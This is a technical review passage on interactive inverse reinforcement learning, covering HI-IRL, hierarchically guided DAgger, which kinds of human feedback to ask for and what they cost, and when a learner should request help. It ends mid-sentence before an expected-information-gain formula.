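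Most of these failures were consistently bad, and therefore informative, because they came from an agent or driver pursuing the wrong aim. HI-IRL's failures come from a half-trained agent that ran out of time, and may show only that it wandered. The version with partly right failures is the closest match to HI-IRL's. The method's success there is encouraging, but it is not direct evidence that the method would work on HI-IRL's failures.

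*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out two requirements of the method: someone must label each demonstration as a success or a failure, and the reward must be a weighted sum of known features. HI-IRL meets the first with its time limit. To avoid the second, Pan and colleagues use a neural network that takes an image of the state as input. The network's last layer outputs a reward, and the layer before it outputs a vector, which serves as the features for the failure term:

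$$r(s)=g(\theta_d,f_s)+\theta_f^\top\, g_{fc1}(\theta_d,f_s).$$

The failure weights now apply to features that change whenever the network learns. With fixed features, maximum-entropy IRL is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, but this guarantee no longer holds when a neural network learns the features.

### Tests on grids and a parking task

Pan and colleagues tested HI-IRL on grids of 12×12, 16×16 and 32×32 squares, with obstacles on some squares, and on a simulated parking task. The parking task had about 5,000 possible states, defined by the car's position and orientation. In every task, a person specified subgoals that the agent could not avoid. They compared HI-IRL with three other methods.

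| Method | Subgoals | Demonstrations after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| HI-IRL | Chosen by a person | The failed subtask |
| Interactive IRL without subgoals | None | The whole task |
| Interactive IRL with random subgoals | Chosen at random | The failed subtask |
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | None | None, because all the demonstrations come at the start |

Each of the three interactive methods began with one full demonstration. Pan and colleagues then compared the number of demonstration steps supplied with the number of steps the trained agent took on test tasks, averaging over five evaluations. In the grid tests, the agent started from new squares in the top-left region and had the same destination as in training.

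The results mostly favour HI-IRL. On the grids, it performed about as well as the interactive method without subgoals, with fewer demonstration steps. In the parking task, it came close to the best possible performance with less demonstration data than the other methods. Pan and colleagues write that HI-IRL needs "only a fraction" of the data that standard IRL needs, but they present the results as curves and do not state the fraction.

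Random subgoals did about as well as the person's subgoals on the 12×12 grid but failed on the 16×16 grid. Pan and colleagues explain that a randomly chosen square is more likely to be close to a necessary one on a small grid. But the difference is modest. If nine squares count as close enough, a random choice finds one of them 6% of the time on an empty 12×12 grid and 4% of the time on an empty 16×16 grid. Luck in which squares were chosen could therefore explain much of the contrast, and only repeating the experiment with many different random choices would show whether it does.

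A random subgoal can also do harm. If it lies off the best route, the partial demonstrations lead to a place the robot doesn't need to visit. Because the program treats these demonstrations as expert behaviour, it may learn that the place is valuable.

On the 32×32 grid, HI-IRL started slightly worse than the version without subgoals but later reached similar performance with fewer demonstration steps. Pan and colleagues do not explain the slow start. Perhaps an agent that has seen only one demonstration of a long route still needs help in many places, so another full demonstration is more useful at first than a demonstration of a single subtask. In that case, it would be better to give a few more full demonstrations before switching to partial ones.

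Standard IRL did worst, but insufficient training may explain some of the gap. Pan and colleagues trained all four methods with the same learning rate and number of iterations, and suggest that standard IRL may have needed more iterations because it had more data to learn from. The comparison therefore can't show how much interaction reduces the need for demonstration data.

The comparison with the version without subgoals is more informative, but HI-IRL may also have had an easier test. If both versions allow 5 extra steps, and HI-IRL allows them on each of three subtasks, a robot on the 40-step route can take 55 steps before HI-IRL requests help. The version without subgoals requests a full demonstration after 45 steps. HI-IRL would then use fewer demonstrations partly because it allows slower crossings. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same total allowance.

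Pan and colleagues also did not test HI-IRL without the failure term, so it is unknown whether the failed attempts helped. Standard IRL lacks this term, but it also lacks interaction, and either omission could explain the difference in results between the two methods.

The method is meant to reduce human work, but these experiments used Dijkstra's algorithm in place of human demonstrators. The algorithm generated demonstrations by finding shortest paths on the map, so they contain no hesitation, detours or mistakes and may be easier to learn from than a person's. A person chose the subgoals, but Pan and colleagues did not measure how long this took or how difficult it was. The reduction in demonstration steps therefore suggests that people would have less to demonstrate, but it doesn't show that the whole job would take them less time.

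The tests are also weak evidence of whether the program found the right reward. The destination and layout stayed the same, so any reward that produced the right behaviour in that layout would pass.

### Do subgoals earn a higher reward?

Pan and colleagues give a theoretical reason for choosing subgoals that every route must pass through. They argue that these states should have a higher reward than the states around them, and that extra demonstrations near subgoals help the program learn this difference.

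The argument starts with two trajectories that differ only in their last state, which is a subgoal in one and an ordinary state in the other. The paper's premise is that, "intuitively", the first will be favoured, so it should have a higher probability. In maximum-entropy IRL, a more probable trajectory has a higher total reward. The difference in reward can only come from the last state, so the subgoal must have the higher reward.

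This reasoning is circular because it assumes the preference it is supposed to derive. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the first trajectory is more probable exactly when its last state has a higher reward. The assumption can also be false, because a robot that has passed through the doorway and is heading for the target has no reason to prefer a step back into it.

Pan and colleagues then argue that states which appear more often in demonstrations will typically have higher rewards. But if every possible trajectory visits the doorway exactly once, the doorway's reward has no effect on the robot's behaviour. Write $r(b)$ for this reward and $R'(\tau)$ for the rest of the trajectory's reward. The probability of the trajectory is then

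$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{r(b)+R'(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{r(b)+R'(\tau')}}=\frac{e^{r(b)}\,e^{R'(\tau)}}{e^{r(b)}\sum_{\tau'}e^{R'(\tau')}}=\frac{e^{R'(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{R'(\tau')}}.$$

The doorway's reward cancels out, so it could be −100 or 100 without changing any probability. (With discounting, the cancellation is exact only if every trajectory reaches the doorway at the same time.)

A state that appears more often in the demonstrations can even end up with a lower reward. Suppose that every trajectory goes through a doorway and then passes a table on either the left or the right, and that the expert goes left 80% of the time. Give each place its own weight, starting at zero. The doorway's count is 1 for both the expert and the robot, so its weight stays at zero. The weight for the left side rises above the doorway's to 0.69, and the weight for the right side falls to −0.69, because a difference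 of 1.39 makes going left four times as likely as going right.

The doorway's reward matters only if some trajectories miss the doorway, for example because the robot runs out of time in the first room. Suppose that a share $q$ of trajectories pass through the doorway once when it has no reward, and the rest never do. Giving it a reward of $\rho$ changes the share to

$$\frac{q\,e^{\rho}}{q\,e^{\rho}+1-q}.$$

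If half the trajectories pass through the doorway, a reward of 1 raises the share to 73%. If 90% do, it raises the share to 96%, and if all of them do, the share stays at 100%. In the four-trajectory example, the program could learn a positive weight for the doorway only because two trajectories stayed in the first room.

Learning from failures suggests a better argument for subgoals than the one Pan and colleagues give. Suppose each state has its own weight and the robot's failed attempts never reach the doorway. If its current policy reaches the doorway in 60% of attempts, the failure term adds $0.6/\lambda$ to the doorway's reward. The failed attempts also miss every square in the next room, but successful routes spread out across that room, so the policy visits most of its squares less often and their rewards rise by less. The failure term can therefore raise the reward most at a bottleneck,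 although a neural network that shares features between states might behave differently.

A reward that cancels out in one building may matter in another. Suppose the program happens to give the doorway a reward of −1, which has no effect while it is the only way through. If someone opens a second, equally convenient door with a reward of 0, the robot will use the original door only 27% of the time. A demonstration in the building with two doors could narrow down the original door's reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates how to choose such environments so that the expert gives as few demonstrations as possible.

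### Later work on the same problems

No one appears to have independently replicated HI-IRL. Pan and colleagues suggested testing it on a real robot and finding ways to choose the subgoals automatically, but later researchers have mostly worked on parts of the method, often outside IRL.

One such part is the test for failure. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) presents an imitation-learning method for robot manipulation that learns a policy directly instead of inferring a reward. To predict failures, it trains a discriminator, a program that learns to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, and compares the output with a threshold that adjusts to the person's preferences during use. This test does not require knowing the shortest route. The paper reports that the method learned from much less data than a leading IRL technique.

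*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) also uses the agent's own attempts to correct the reward. It first trains a reward model on expert demonstrations divided into subtasks. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent then practises with this reward, and the method retrains the reward model on both the expert demonstrations and the agent's imperfect attempts. These attempts cover many states that experts never visit, where a model trained only on expert data can give the wrong reward. Asking people to divide all of these attempts into subtasks would be slow and prone to error, so the method divides them using a threshold for each subtask, calculated from how closely the expert's states match a description of that subtask.

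Other methods also learn from failure. Xie, Li and Zhang, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed an IRL method for continuous movements that does not need a model of where each action leads. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, address ordinary reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. They train a discriminator to measure how much the agent's behaviour differs from past failures, and use the result as a reward at every step. They report that this performs about as well as existing methods. Neither method asks a person to demonstrate the subtasks the agent failed, so they support the idea of learning from failure more than they support HI-IRL as a whole.

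HI-IRL uses a single reward for the whole task, which may cause difficulties when subtasks conflict. Suppose the robot has to fetch a key from a dead-end corridor and then leave the same way. If the state records only the robot's position, no single policy can do both, because the robot must move one way through each square before it has the key and the opposite way afterwards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) warns that fitting one reward to a series of subgoals like this is likely to produce a reward of zero everywhere. It instead divides the demonstrations at the subgoals and fits a separate reward to each part, without asking a person for further help. Adding "has the key" to the state would also remove the conflict, but someone would first have to notice that the key matters.

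## What to ask the human for, and what each answer costs

A person can help a failing agent by demonstrating the subtask, naming the subgoal it should have chosen, correcting its actions one by one, saying whether it succeeded, or saying which of two attempts went better. The table compares these kinds of feedback for a task with 10 subtasks of 10 steps each. It counts one unit of human effort for each demonstrated step, each label and each look at a result.

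| Answer | What the learner finds out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | One good way to do the whole task | 100 |
| Partial demonstration | One good way to do one subtask | 10 |
| The right subgoal at each of 10 decision points | What to do next, but not how | 10 |
| The right action at each step of one subtask | What to do in the states the agent itself reached | 10 |
| Inspection | Whether the agent achieved a subgoal, or the whole task | 1 |
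| Comparison of two outcomes | Which of the two is better | 2 |

Partial demonstrations and action labels take the same human effort here, but they cover different states. A demonstration shows the states an expert passes through. An agent that copies it imperfectly soon drifts into other states, and action labels show the agent what to do there.

### What an answer reveals about the reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such answers as choices from a set of options. In their model, the probability that a person chooses option $c^*$ from the set $\mathcal C$ is

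$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))},$$

where $\psi(c)$ is the trajectory that option $c$ stands for, and a larger $\beta$ means that the person picks the better option more reliably. For a comparison, the set contains two trajectories. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have performed, and with $\beta=1$ the formula is the maximum-entropy one.

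In the earlier example of the robot with four possible trajectories, suppose that the person always picks the best option. A demonstration that passes the doorway without a bump shows that the doorway's weight is not negative and the bump's weight is not positive, which leaves a quarter of all possible pairs of weights. A comparison leaves half of them. If both trajectories pass the doorway and only one includes a bump, the answer shows the sign of the bump's weight but nothing about the doorway's. To teach the agent about a subgoal, the person should therefore compare an attempt that reached it with one that didn't.

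Comparisons can also settle questions that demonstrations leave open, such as whether getting through the doorway is worth hitting a chair. The best trajectory gets through without hitting one, so a perfect demonstrator never reveals the answer. Comparing an attempt that gets through but hits a chair with an attempt that does neither reveals it, and halves the remaining quarter. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that the full set of comparisons between trajectories leaves less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations or corrections do. That result applies to the full set rather than to a single answer, and the 20-choice crossing has about a million trajectories, which make about 550 billion pairs.

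Skalse and colleagues find that people's comparisons of whole attempts cannot detect potential shaping, so they cannot distinguish a reward given at the target from one also given for progress. Comparisons of fragments of any length make this distinction possible, given unlimited data and a person whose mistakes follow the formula exactly. The mistakes help because how often a person picks the worse option shows how close the two options are, while error-free choices show only which is better.

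Asking people to compare attempts is risky when rewards are sparse. If only reaching the target earns a reward, two failed attempts earn the same amount, and a person who chose by reward alone would pick between them at random. Real people will probably prefer the attempt that got further. A program that infers the reward from this preference will assign value to progress itself.

The other answers in the table reveal less about the reward. For an action label, the human picks one of the actions available in a state. Jeon and colleagues suggest judging those actions by the total reward that would follow, so the label doesn't separate immediate reward from later reward. A passed inspection shows that the robot reached the doorway, but not whether it took a good route or how much the doorway is worth.

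Jeon and colleagues point out that a program learning from demonstrations doesn't observe the set of options the person chose from, so it may assume the wrong set. If the person steers the robot with a joystick that cannot make tight turns, the program may conclude that tight turns are bad.

People can judge attempts at a task without being able to do it themselves. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learned from people's ratings and outperformed the people who rated it. In another method it describes, people compared clips of one or two seconds, and the number of answers could be as low as 1% of the number of actions the agent took. For tasks with subgoals, the survey suggests that people could compare the outcomes of subtasks, which would give the clips natural boundaries.

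### Inspect first, label later

*Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) combines answers that take the human little effort with answers that take more. The agent learns policies by imitation, and in one version partly by reinforcement learning. It never infers a reward from demonstrations, so the method is not IRL.

The agent works on two levels. A high-level policy, which they call the meta-controller, chooses the next subgoal. A separate low-level policy for each subgoal then chooses the actions. The expert can answer six kinds of query:

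- **Hierarchical demonstration:** perform the whole task and mark the subgoals.
- **Subgoal labels:** give a good next subgoal at each point where the agent chose one.
- **Action labels for a subtask:** give a good action at each step of the agent's attempt at one subgoal.
- **Action labels for the whole attempt:** do the same from start to finish, ignoring the subgoals.
- **Inspection of a subtask:** say whether the agent achieved the subgoal.
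- **Inspection of the whole attempt:** say whether it completed the task.

Their best method builds on DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm in which the expert labels the actions in the agent's own attempts. They call it hierarchically guided DAgger, or hg-DAgger. After some hierarchical demonstrations to start with, each round goes as follows:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, and the expert inspects the result. If the agent succeeded, the expert does nothing more.
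2. If it failed, the expert labels the right subgoal at every point where the agent chose one.
3. The expert then goes through the subtasks in order and inspects each one, stopping if the agent chose a wrong subgoal.
4. At the first subtask where the subgoal was right but the agent failed to achieve it, the expert labels the actions and stops.
5. The agent retrains both levels on the new labels.

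Suppose a robot should go north twice but goes north and then east, where it bumps into the furniture. The expert labels the second choice "north" and corrects none of the robot's actions in the east room, because a robot that chose the right directions would not be there. Le and colleagues call this guidance. The expert's high-level answers limit the low-level ones to subtasks the agent has not yet mastered, in places where it needs to master them.

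### Two bounds on the expert's cost

Le and colleagues compare hg-DAgger with a "flat" version of DAgger that ignores the subgoals. They have the expert inspect the flat version's attempts too, and label its actions only after a failed attempt.

The analysis assumes that the agent picks each policy from a finite list of candidates, and that the list includes the expert's own policy. The agent follows the majority of the remaining candidates. After each mistake, it removes the candidates that were wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. With 1,024 candidates, it can therefore make at most 10 mistakes.

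Let $C^I$ stand for the cost of an inspection and $C^L$ for the cost of a set of labels. After $T$ attempts, the expert's total cost with hg-DAgger is at most

$$TC^I_{\text{full}}+\big(\log_2|\mathcal M|+|\mathcal G_{\text{opt}}|\log_2|\Pi|\big)\big(C^L_{\text{high}}+H\,C^I_{\text{sub}}\big)+|\mathcal G_{\text{opt}}|\log_2|\Pi|\;C^L_{\text{sub}}.$$

With flat DAgger, it is at most

$$TC^I_{\text{full}}+\big(\log_2|\mathcal M|+|\mathcal G|\log_2|\Pi|\big)\,C^L_{\text{full}}.$$

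Here $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of candidate meta-controllers, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies for each subgoal, and $H$ the maximum number of subtasks in an attempt. There are $|\mathcal G|$ subgoals, of which the expert uses $|\mathcal G_{\text{opt}}|$.

The expert inspects every attempt under both methods. After a failure under flat DAgger, the expert labels every action in the attempt. After a failure under hg-DAgger, the expert labels the subgoals and inspects up to $H$ subtasks. If the agent chose the right subgoal but failed to achieve it, the expert also labels the actions in that one subtask.

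Leaving out the inspections of whole attempts, the ratio of the two bounds is at most

$$\frac{C^L_{\text{high}}+H\,C^I_{\text{sub}}+C^L_{\text{sub}}}{C^L_{\text{full}}}.$$

Suppose a label's cost equals its length, an inspection costs 1, and the task has 10 subtasks of 10 steps each. The ratio is $(10+10+10)/100=0.3$, so hg-DAgger reduces the bound on the cost of labelling and checking failed attempts by 70%. Other ways of dividing the same 100 steps give different ratios.

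| Division of 100 steps | Subgoal labels | Subtask inspections | Action labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 subtasks of 50 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 0.54 |
| 5 subtasks of 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 10 subtasks of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 20 subtasks of 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 50 subtasks of 2 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 1.02 |

The best division has about seven subtasks, with a ratio of 0.28. With 50 subtasks, the expert would do better ignoring the subgoals. The saving also depends on inspections taking little effort. With 10 subtasks, it disappears if inspecting a subtask takes 8 units of effort, nearly as much as labelling its 10 actions.

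Dividing the task into subgoals does not reduce the cost of inspecting every attempt, $TC^I_{\text{full}}$, which is the same in both bounds. With 1,024 candidate meta-controllers and 1,024 candidate policies for each of 10 subgoals, the agent can fail at most 110 times. These failures cost at most 11,000 with flat DAgger and 3,200 with hg-DAgger.

| Attempts inspected | Flat DAgger, total | hg-DAgger, total | Ratio |
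|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 4,200 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 21,000 | 13,200 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 111,000 | 103,200 | 0.93 |

A long training run therefore loses most of the saving unless the task itself reports success, or a program can check for it.

Both formulas are upper limits, so their ratio doesn't prove that hg-DAgger needs less human effort on any given task, because flat DAgger might stay far below its limit. The analysis also assumes that an attempt succeeds whenever the agent chooses the right subgoals and achieves each of them. A robot that reaches the doorway but has dropped the key on the way would pass the doorway inspection and still fail the task. Someone has to define the subgoals so that this cannot happen.

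### Mazes and Montezuma's Revenge

Le and colleagues first tested the method on mazes of 16 rooms arranged four by four. The agent saw each maze from above and had to reach a target within 100 steps without stepping into lava. Its five possible subgoals were the next room to the north, south, east or west, and the target. The researchers generated 2,000 mazes and kept half for testing.

With hg-DAgger, the agent's success rate on test mazes approached 100% in under 1,000 episodes, higher than with any other imitation method tested. The agent also needed only a fraction of the action labels that flat DAgger did, most of them early in training. Later it mainly needed subgoal labels. A typical maze took 10 to 12 subtasks of about five steps each. The ratio above is about 0.5 for such a maze, so the mazes were not an especially favourable case.

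However, the expert was a program that calculated the best action for every square from a complete map. Le and colleagues counted the effort of labeling an attempt as the attempt's length and the effort of an inspection as 1. The experiment shows how many answers the method needs, but not how long a person would take to give them.

A second version of the method replaces the action labels with reinforcement learning. The expert still labels subgoals, but each low-level policy learns by trial and error from a reward for achieving its subgoal. In the mazes, this version needed more subgoal labels than hg-DAgger because the low-level policies learned slowly and whole attempts kept failing. The agent also takes more environment steps and makes more mistakes for the expert to look at.

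Le and colleagues used this version on the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known to be hard for reinforcement learning. The agent had to go to the bottom of a staircase, fetch a key, return to the staircase and reach a door, which takes more than 200 actions. It learned the first three subgoals in 81 of 100 runs, each limited to four million frames of low-level training. In almost half, it failed to learn the fourth, the long trip to the door. Le and colleagues note that another subgoal along the way could shorten that trip.

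The comparison method used hierarchical reinforcement learning and had to learn for itself which subgoal to choose. It had only the first two subgoals to choose from, and it never mastered fetching the key. When it chose a bad subgoal, the low-level policies kept learning from experience in irrelevant places. The comparison is good evidence that a person should choose the subgoals, but it doesn't test the value of inspections or action labels.

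The game also shows that the number of labels may be a poor measure of human work. Six of the 100 runs used more than 20,000 subgoal labels each, but the order of the four subgoals never changes, so a person has to state it only once and a program can then produce the labels. Another program detected success by checking whether at least 30% of the pixels in a small box had changed.

An IRL method could use the same order of questions and the same way of measuring human effort. In HI-IRL, the time limit already acts as an automatic inspection of each subtask, and the fixed sequence of subgoals makes subgoal labels unnecessary. The bounds don't apply, because they rely on a separate policy for each subgoal, so that learning one subtask cannot worsen another. In HI-IRL, all the subtasks share one reward, so a new demonstration of one can change the agent's behaviour in the rest.

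### Yes-or-no questions in inverse reinforcement learning

In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) infer a reward and use yes-or-no answers to find out which subgoals the task requires. Their method is for tasks where the right move depends on what the agent has already done, such as one where a robot must fetch a key from a dead end and come back.

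The program starts with a list of possible subgoals, but not the sequences of them that complete the task. It proposes one sequence at a time, and the human answers whether that sequence would complete the task. It uses the answers to build a finite automaton, a diagram of the task's stages in which each subgoal leads from one stage to another. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL with the current stage as part of the state, so the same square can have one reward before the robot has the key and another afterwards. If the resulting policy fails too often, the program searches for a sequence that the automaton misclassifies and begins another round of questions.

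They tested it on a simulated aircraft flying over a grid with four types of region. In the hardest task, the aircraft had to visit one region of each type in a fixed order and then return to the first type, and any other order meant failure. The program found the correct automaton for all three of their tasks in at most three rounds. On 10 new maps, the average success rates were:

| Method | Easiest task | Hardest task |
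|---|---|---|
| IRL with the inferred automaton | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IRL with a record of which region types the agent has visited | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| IRL without memory | 0.002 | 0.003 |

On the easiest task, a simple record of which types of region the aircraft had visited worked nearly as well as asking the human questions, so the questions were worth asking only when the task had a complicated structure. Memarian and colleagues say the record failed on the hardest task because one type of region comes up twice, but this may not be the whole explanation. Once the aircraft has visited all four types, only the return to the first remains, so the record contains enough information to choose the next region.

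Answering the questions also takes more work than it sounds. The demonstrator has to carry out the proposed sequence and see whether the environment reports success. After each yes, the demonstrator performs the sequence several more times to provide data for IRL. A single yes or no can therefore take as much work as a full demonstration. Memarian and colleagues do not report how many questions the algorithm asked. There are 1,364 sequences of one to five regions, and only one of them completes the hardest task. The algorithm does not have to try them all, but many of its questions are bound to get a no.

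Someone who knows the task could answer many such questions without moving, for example whether getting the torch and leaving would be enough. Answering would then take as little effort as an inspection, though the method would still need demonstrations. It also needs an environment that signals when the task is complete. This signal is itself a sparse reward, so the program does not infer the reward from human behaviour alone.

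### Which state is closer to the goal?

In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), a person sees two states that the agent has reached and clicks on the one closer to the goal, or on "I don't know". Each answer takes a few seconds. The program fits a distance score to the answers. It then picks a state with a promising score, sends the agent back there and lets it explore at random.

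These answers guide the agent's exploration but never become a reward. The agent learns from its own attempts by treating whatever state it reached as the goal, so even a failed attempt is an example of how to reach some state. A wrong answer may send the agent to explore a useless area, but it doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve. This avoids the problem described above, where a program learns a preference for progress as part of the reward. In simulations, Torne and colleagues found that the agent did better when comparisons guided its exploration than when it learned a reward from them.

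In one study's largest test with people, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers about a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, typically taking less than two minutes for 30 answers. The arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, and it learned faster from these answers than from ones a program calculated with a simple distance formula. To help the volunteers judge how close the arm was to finishing, the instructions listed the three steps and included a video of a successful attempt, so somebody had already divided the task into subgoals.

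One person gave about 130 answers while a real robot learned to pick up and place objects, and 150 while it learned to draw the letter U. Both policies started from five demonstrations. Demonstrations also supply comparisons without any questions, because later states are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones. A demonstration of 40 steps contains 820 such pairs, but they overlap so much that they give far less information than 820 separate answers.

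A person could instead pick the state from which the agent should explore next. In simulations with synthetic answers, Torne and colleagues' method needed about half as many answers as a method that asks for such states, because its distance score also applies to states that nobody has judged. Both methods use reinforcement learning with a known goal, and they show how to guide exploration with little human input. An IRL learner without a map would need such guidance, but these methods don't show how well it could infer a reward.

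### Information for the effort

Asking the fewest questions doesn't necessarily save the most human work, because some answers take much more work than others. *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes choosing the question with the most expected information per unit of human effort, such as response time or mental effort. By this measure, an inspection is worthwhile only while its result is uncertain. It yields one bit if the agent succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if the agent succeeds 99% of the time. In Le and colleagues' method, inspections of whole attempts therefore become less informative as the agent improves, though each takes as much work as before.

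*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) lets a robot choose, for each task, whether to ask about the person's preference, ask for a demonstration of a skill, do the task itself or leave it to the person. Each option has its own cost. For a task that comes up only once, leaving it to the person may well have the lowest cost.

Different kinds of answers can also be combined. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) starts with demonstrations, which give a rough estimate of the reward, then refines that estimate with comparisons. The paper proves that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse, provided that people choose according to a formula like Jeon and colleagues'. The program can choose comparisons based on what it has learned from the demonstrations, but it can't choose what people demonstrate.

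No kind of answer is best for every task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, with 10,000 items of each kind. Descriptions, which rate a whole group of similar states and actions at once, generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. The researchers generated all the feedback from the true reward or from expert agents. They also compared equal numbers of items rather than equal amounts of human time, although a person can rate a clip much faster than they can give a demonstration.

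*CueLearner* (2025) is designed as a compromise between ratings and demonstrations. The person picks a change to the agent's action from a short list, such as moving further to the left, without having to know the best action. This is more informative than "good" or "bad" and easier to give than an action label.

Recent work on real robots suggests that long tasks remain difficult even with frequent human help. The reinforcement learning method in *OHP-RL* (2026) treats each human intervention as evidence of what the person prefers, and needed fewer interventions as a result. It did well on three manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, but the paper reports that learning gets harder as the horizon grows. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) trains a robot by reinforcement learning on one subtask at a time, without human corrections during the attempts. It also counts the work of resetting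 the scene after an attempt, which the table at the start of this section omits. The three other methods it compares all need a person to do this, while its own method did it automatically in tasks with LEGO and a cable. In a task with earbuds, a person still had to check the automatic success labels and reset the scene whenever the robot could not.

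## When to ask the human

HI-IRL requests a demonstration as soon as the robot runs out of time on a subtask. A program could instead ask on a fixed schedule, whenever it cannot predict what the expert would do, or whenever it expects an answer to be especially informative. These rules require different amounts of computation, and each can waste the person's time in a different way.

### Fixed schedules

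A program that asks for demonstrations on a fixed schedule only has to count to know when to ask, but it may request demonstrations the robot doesn't need. Suppose it asks the person to demonstrate the three subtasks of the 40-step route in turn, although the robot has trouble only with the 20-step middle one. Half of the demonstrated steps then cover subtasks the robot has already learned. If the robot starts failing just after a demonstration of the middle subtask, it has to wait through two irrelevant demonstrations before it gets help.

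*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares a rotation of this kind with a program that picks the environment where the next demonstration would be most informative. The program doesn't decide when to ask for a demonstration. In one test, a simulated expert demonstrated in mazes that had the same rewards but different walls. With 100 mazes to choose from, the selective program did as well after 20 demonstrations as the rotation did after 100. This advantage depends on some environments being more informative than others. The order made no difference when every environment revealed the same information about the reward, and when the environments were all about equally different from each other, the selective program used them almost equally often, much like the rotation.

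A schedule might still help at the start, when the program has too little data to judge which requests are informative. The paper's theoretical guarantee relies on such a warm-up, and its main method uses a third of the requests for it. In the mazes, however, that method took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with a version without one.

### Waiting for a failure

The program has to recognise a failure before it can ask the human about it. HI-IRL uses a time limit for this, and the result depends heavily on how many extra steps the limit allows.

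Consider two robots on the 20-step middle subtask. Robot A knows the shortest route, but one move in ten fails and leaves it where it was. Robot B has the same fault and also walks ten squares into a dead end and back, so it needs 40 successful moves. The table shows how often each exceeds the time limit.

| Allowance | Time limit | Robot A exceeds it | Robot B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 22 steps | 38% | 100% |
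| 5 steps | 25 steps | 3% | 100% |
| 20 steps | 40 steps | Under 0.1% | 99% |
| 40 steps | 60 steps | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With an allowance of 2, ten attempts by robot A lead to about four demonstrations, or 76 steps, of a route it already knows. HI-IRL would also store the four attempts that led to those demonstrations as examples of what to avoid. With an allowance of 40, robot B can take three times as long as necessary and still pass, so the person is never asked to correct the detour.

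Allowances of 5 and 20 both work well here, but only because the detour is so long. If robot B went four squares the wrong way and back, it would nearly always pass with an allowance of 20. The programmer could instead keep a strict limit and wait for two failures in a row. With an allowance of 2, this would reduce robot A's needless requests from 38% of attempts to 14% of pairs of attempts, but a robot that needed help would have to fail twice to get it.

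No allowance will detect a robot that takes a bad route quickly. For example, if the shortest way to the doorway leads through mud that the owner wants the robot to avoid, the robot passes the test every time it goes that way. Some failures also come too late to be useful, such as entering the "jail" square in Bajgar and colleagues' grid.

### Asking when the program is uncertain

A program can request help before a failure if it can measure its uncertainty. Maximum-entropy IRL, as HI-IRL uses it, returns a single set of reward weights and no measure of uncertainty. Bayesian IRL starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it after each demonstration. The program can then sample rewards that fit the demonstrations and check whether they predict the same behaviour.

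Some robots apply this kind of rule while they work. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) describe a method in which the robot asks for the right action when it meets a situation where its confidence is low. They call this strategy "mellow" because the robot asks about anything at all informative rather than looking for the best question, so the person may get many questions of little value.

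A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the expert's predicted action, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. This entropy can be high because the reward is uncertain or because the expert has no preference among the actions. In the jail square, all five actions leave the agent where it is, so a simulated expert picks among them at random. The entropy there is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions, and more demonstrations won't reduce it. Bajgar and colleagues tested an earlier rule that adds up these entropies along a trajectory. Under this rule, the program requested every demonstration from the jail square, so it learned nothing.

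Choosing questions by entropy can also lead the robot to ask about states where it already knows what to do. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In the first, the better action earns either 5 or 7 and the other earns 1. In the second, the two actions are probably equally good, but there is an 18% chance that one is better. A rule that measures uncertainty about the expert's exact action probabilities gives the first state a score of 1 bit and the second 0.86, so the robot asks about the first. The answer cannot change what the robot should do there, and it would reveal little about the reward, because the expert would choose the better action more than 99.9% of the time whether it earns 5 or 7.

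Uncertainty rules also miss confident mistakes. If every reward the program rates as likely is wrong in the same way, their predictions agree and the program makes no request. A failed attempt could expose the mistake, so it is worth keeping a failure rule even in a program that measures its uncertainty.

### Expected information gain

Bajgar and colleagues avoid the jail problem by asking how much a demonstration would change the program's beliefs about the reward. The formula for choosing a request is called an acquisition function, and theirs is the expected information gain. For a demonstration that starts at square $s_0$, it is

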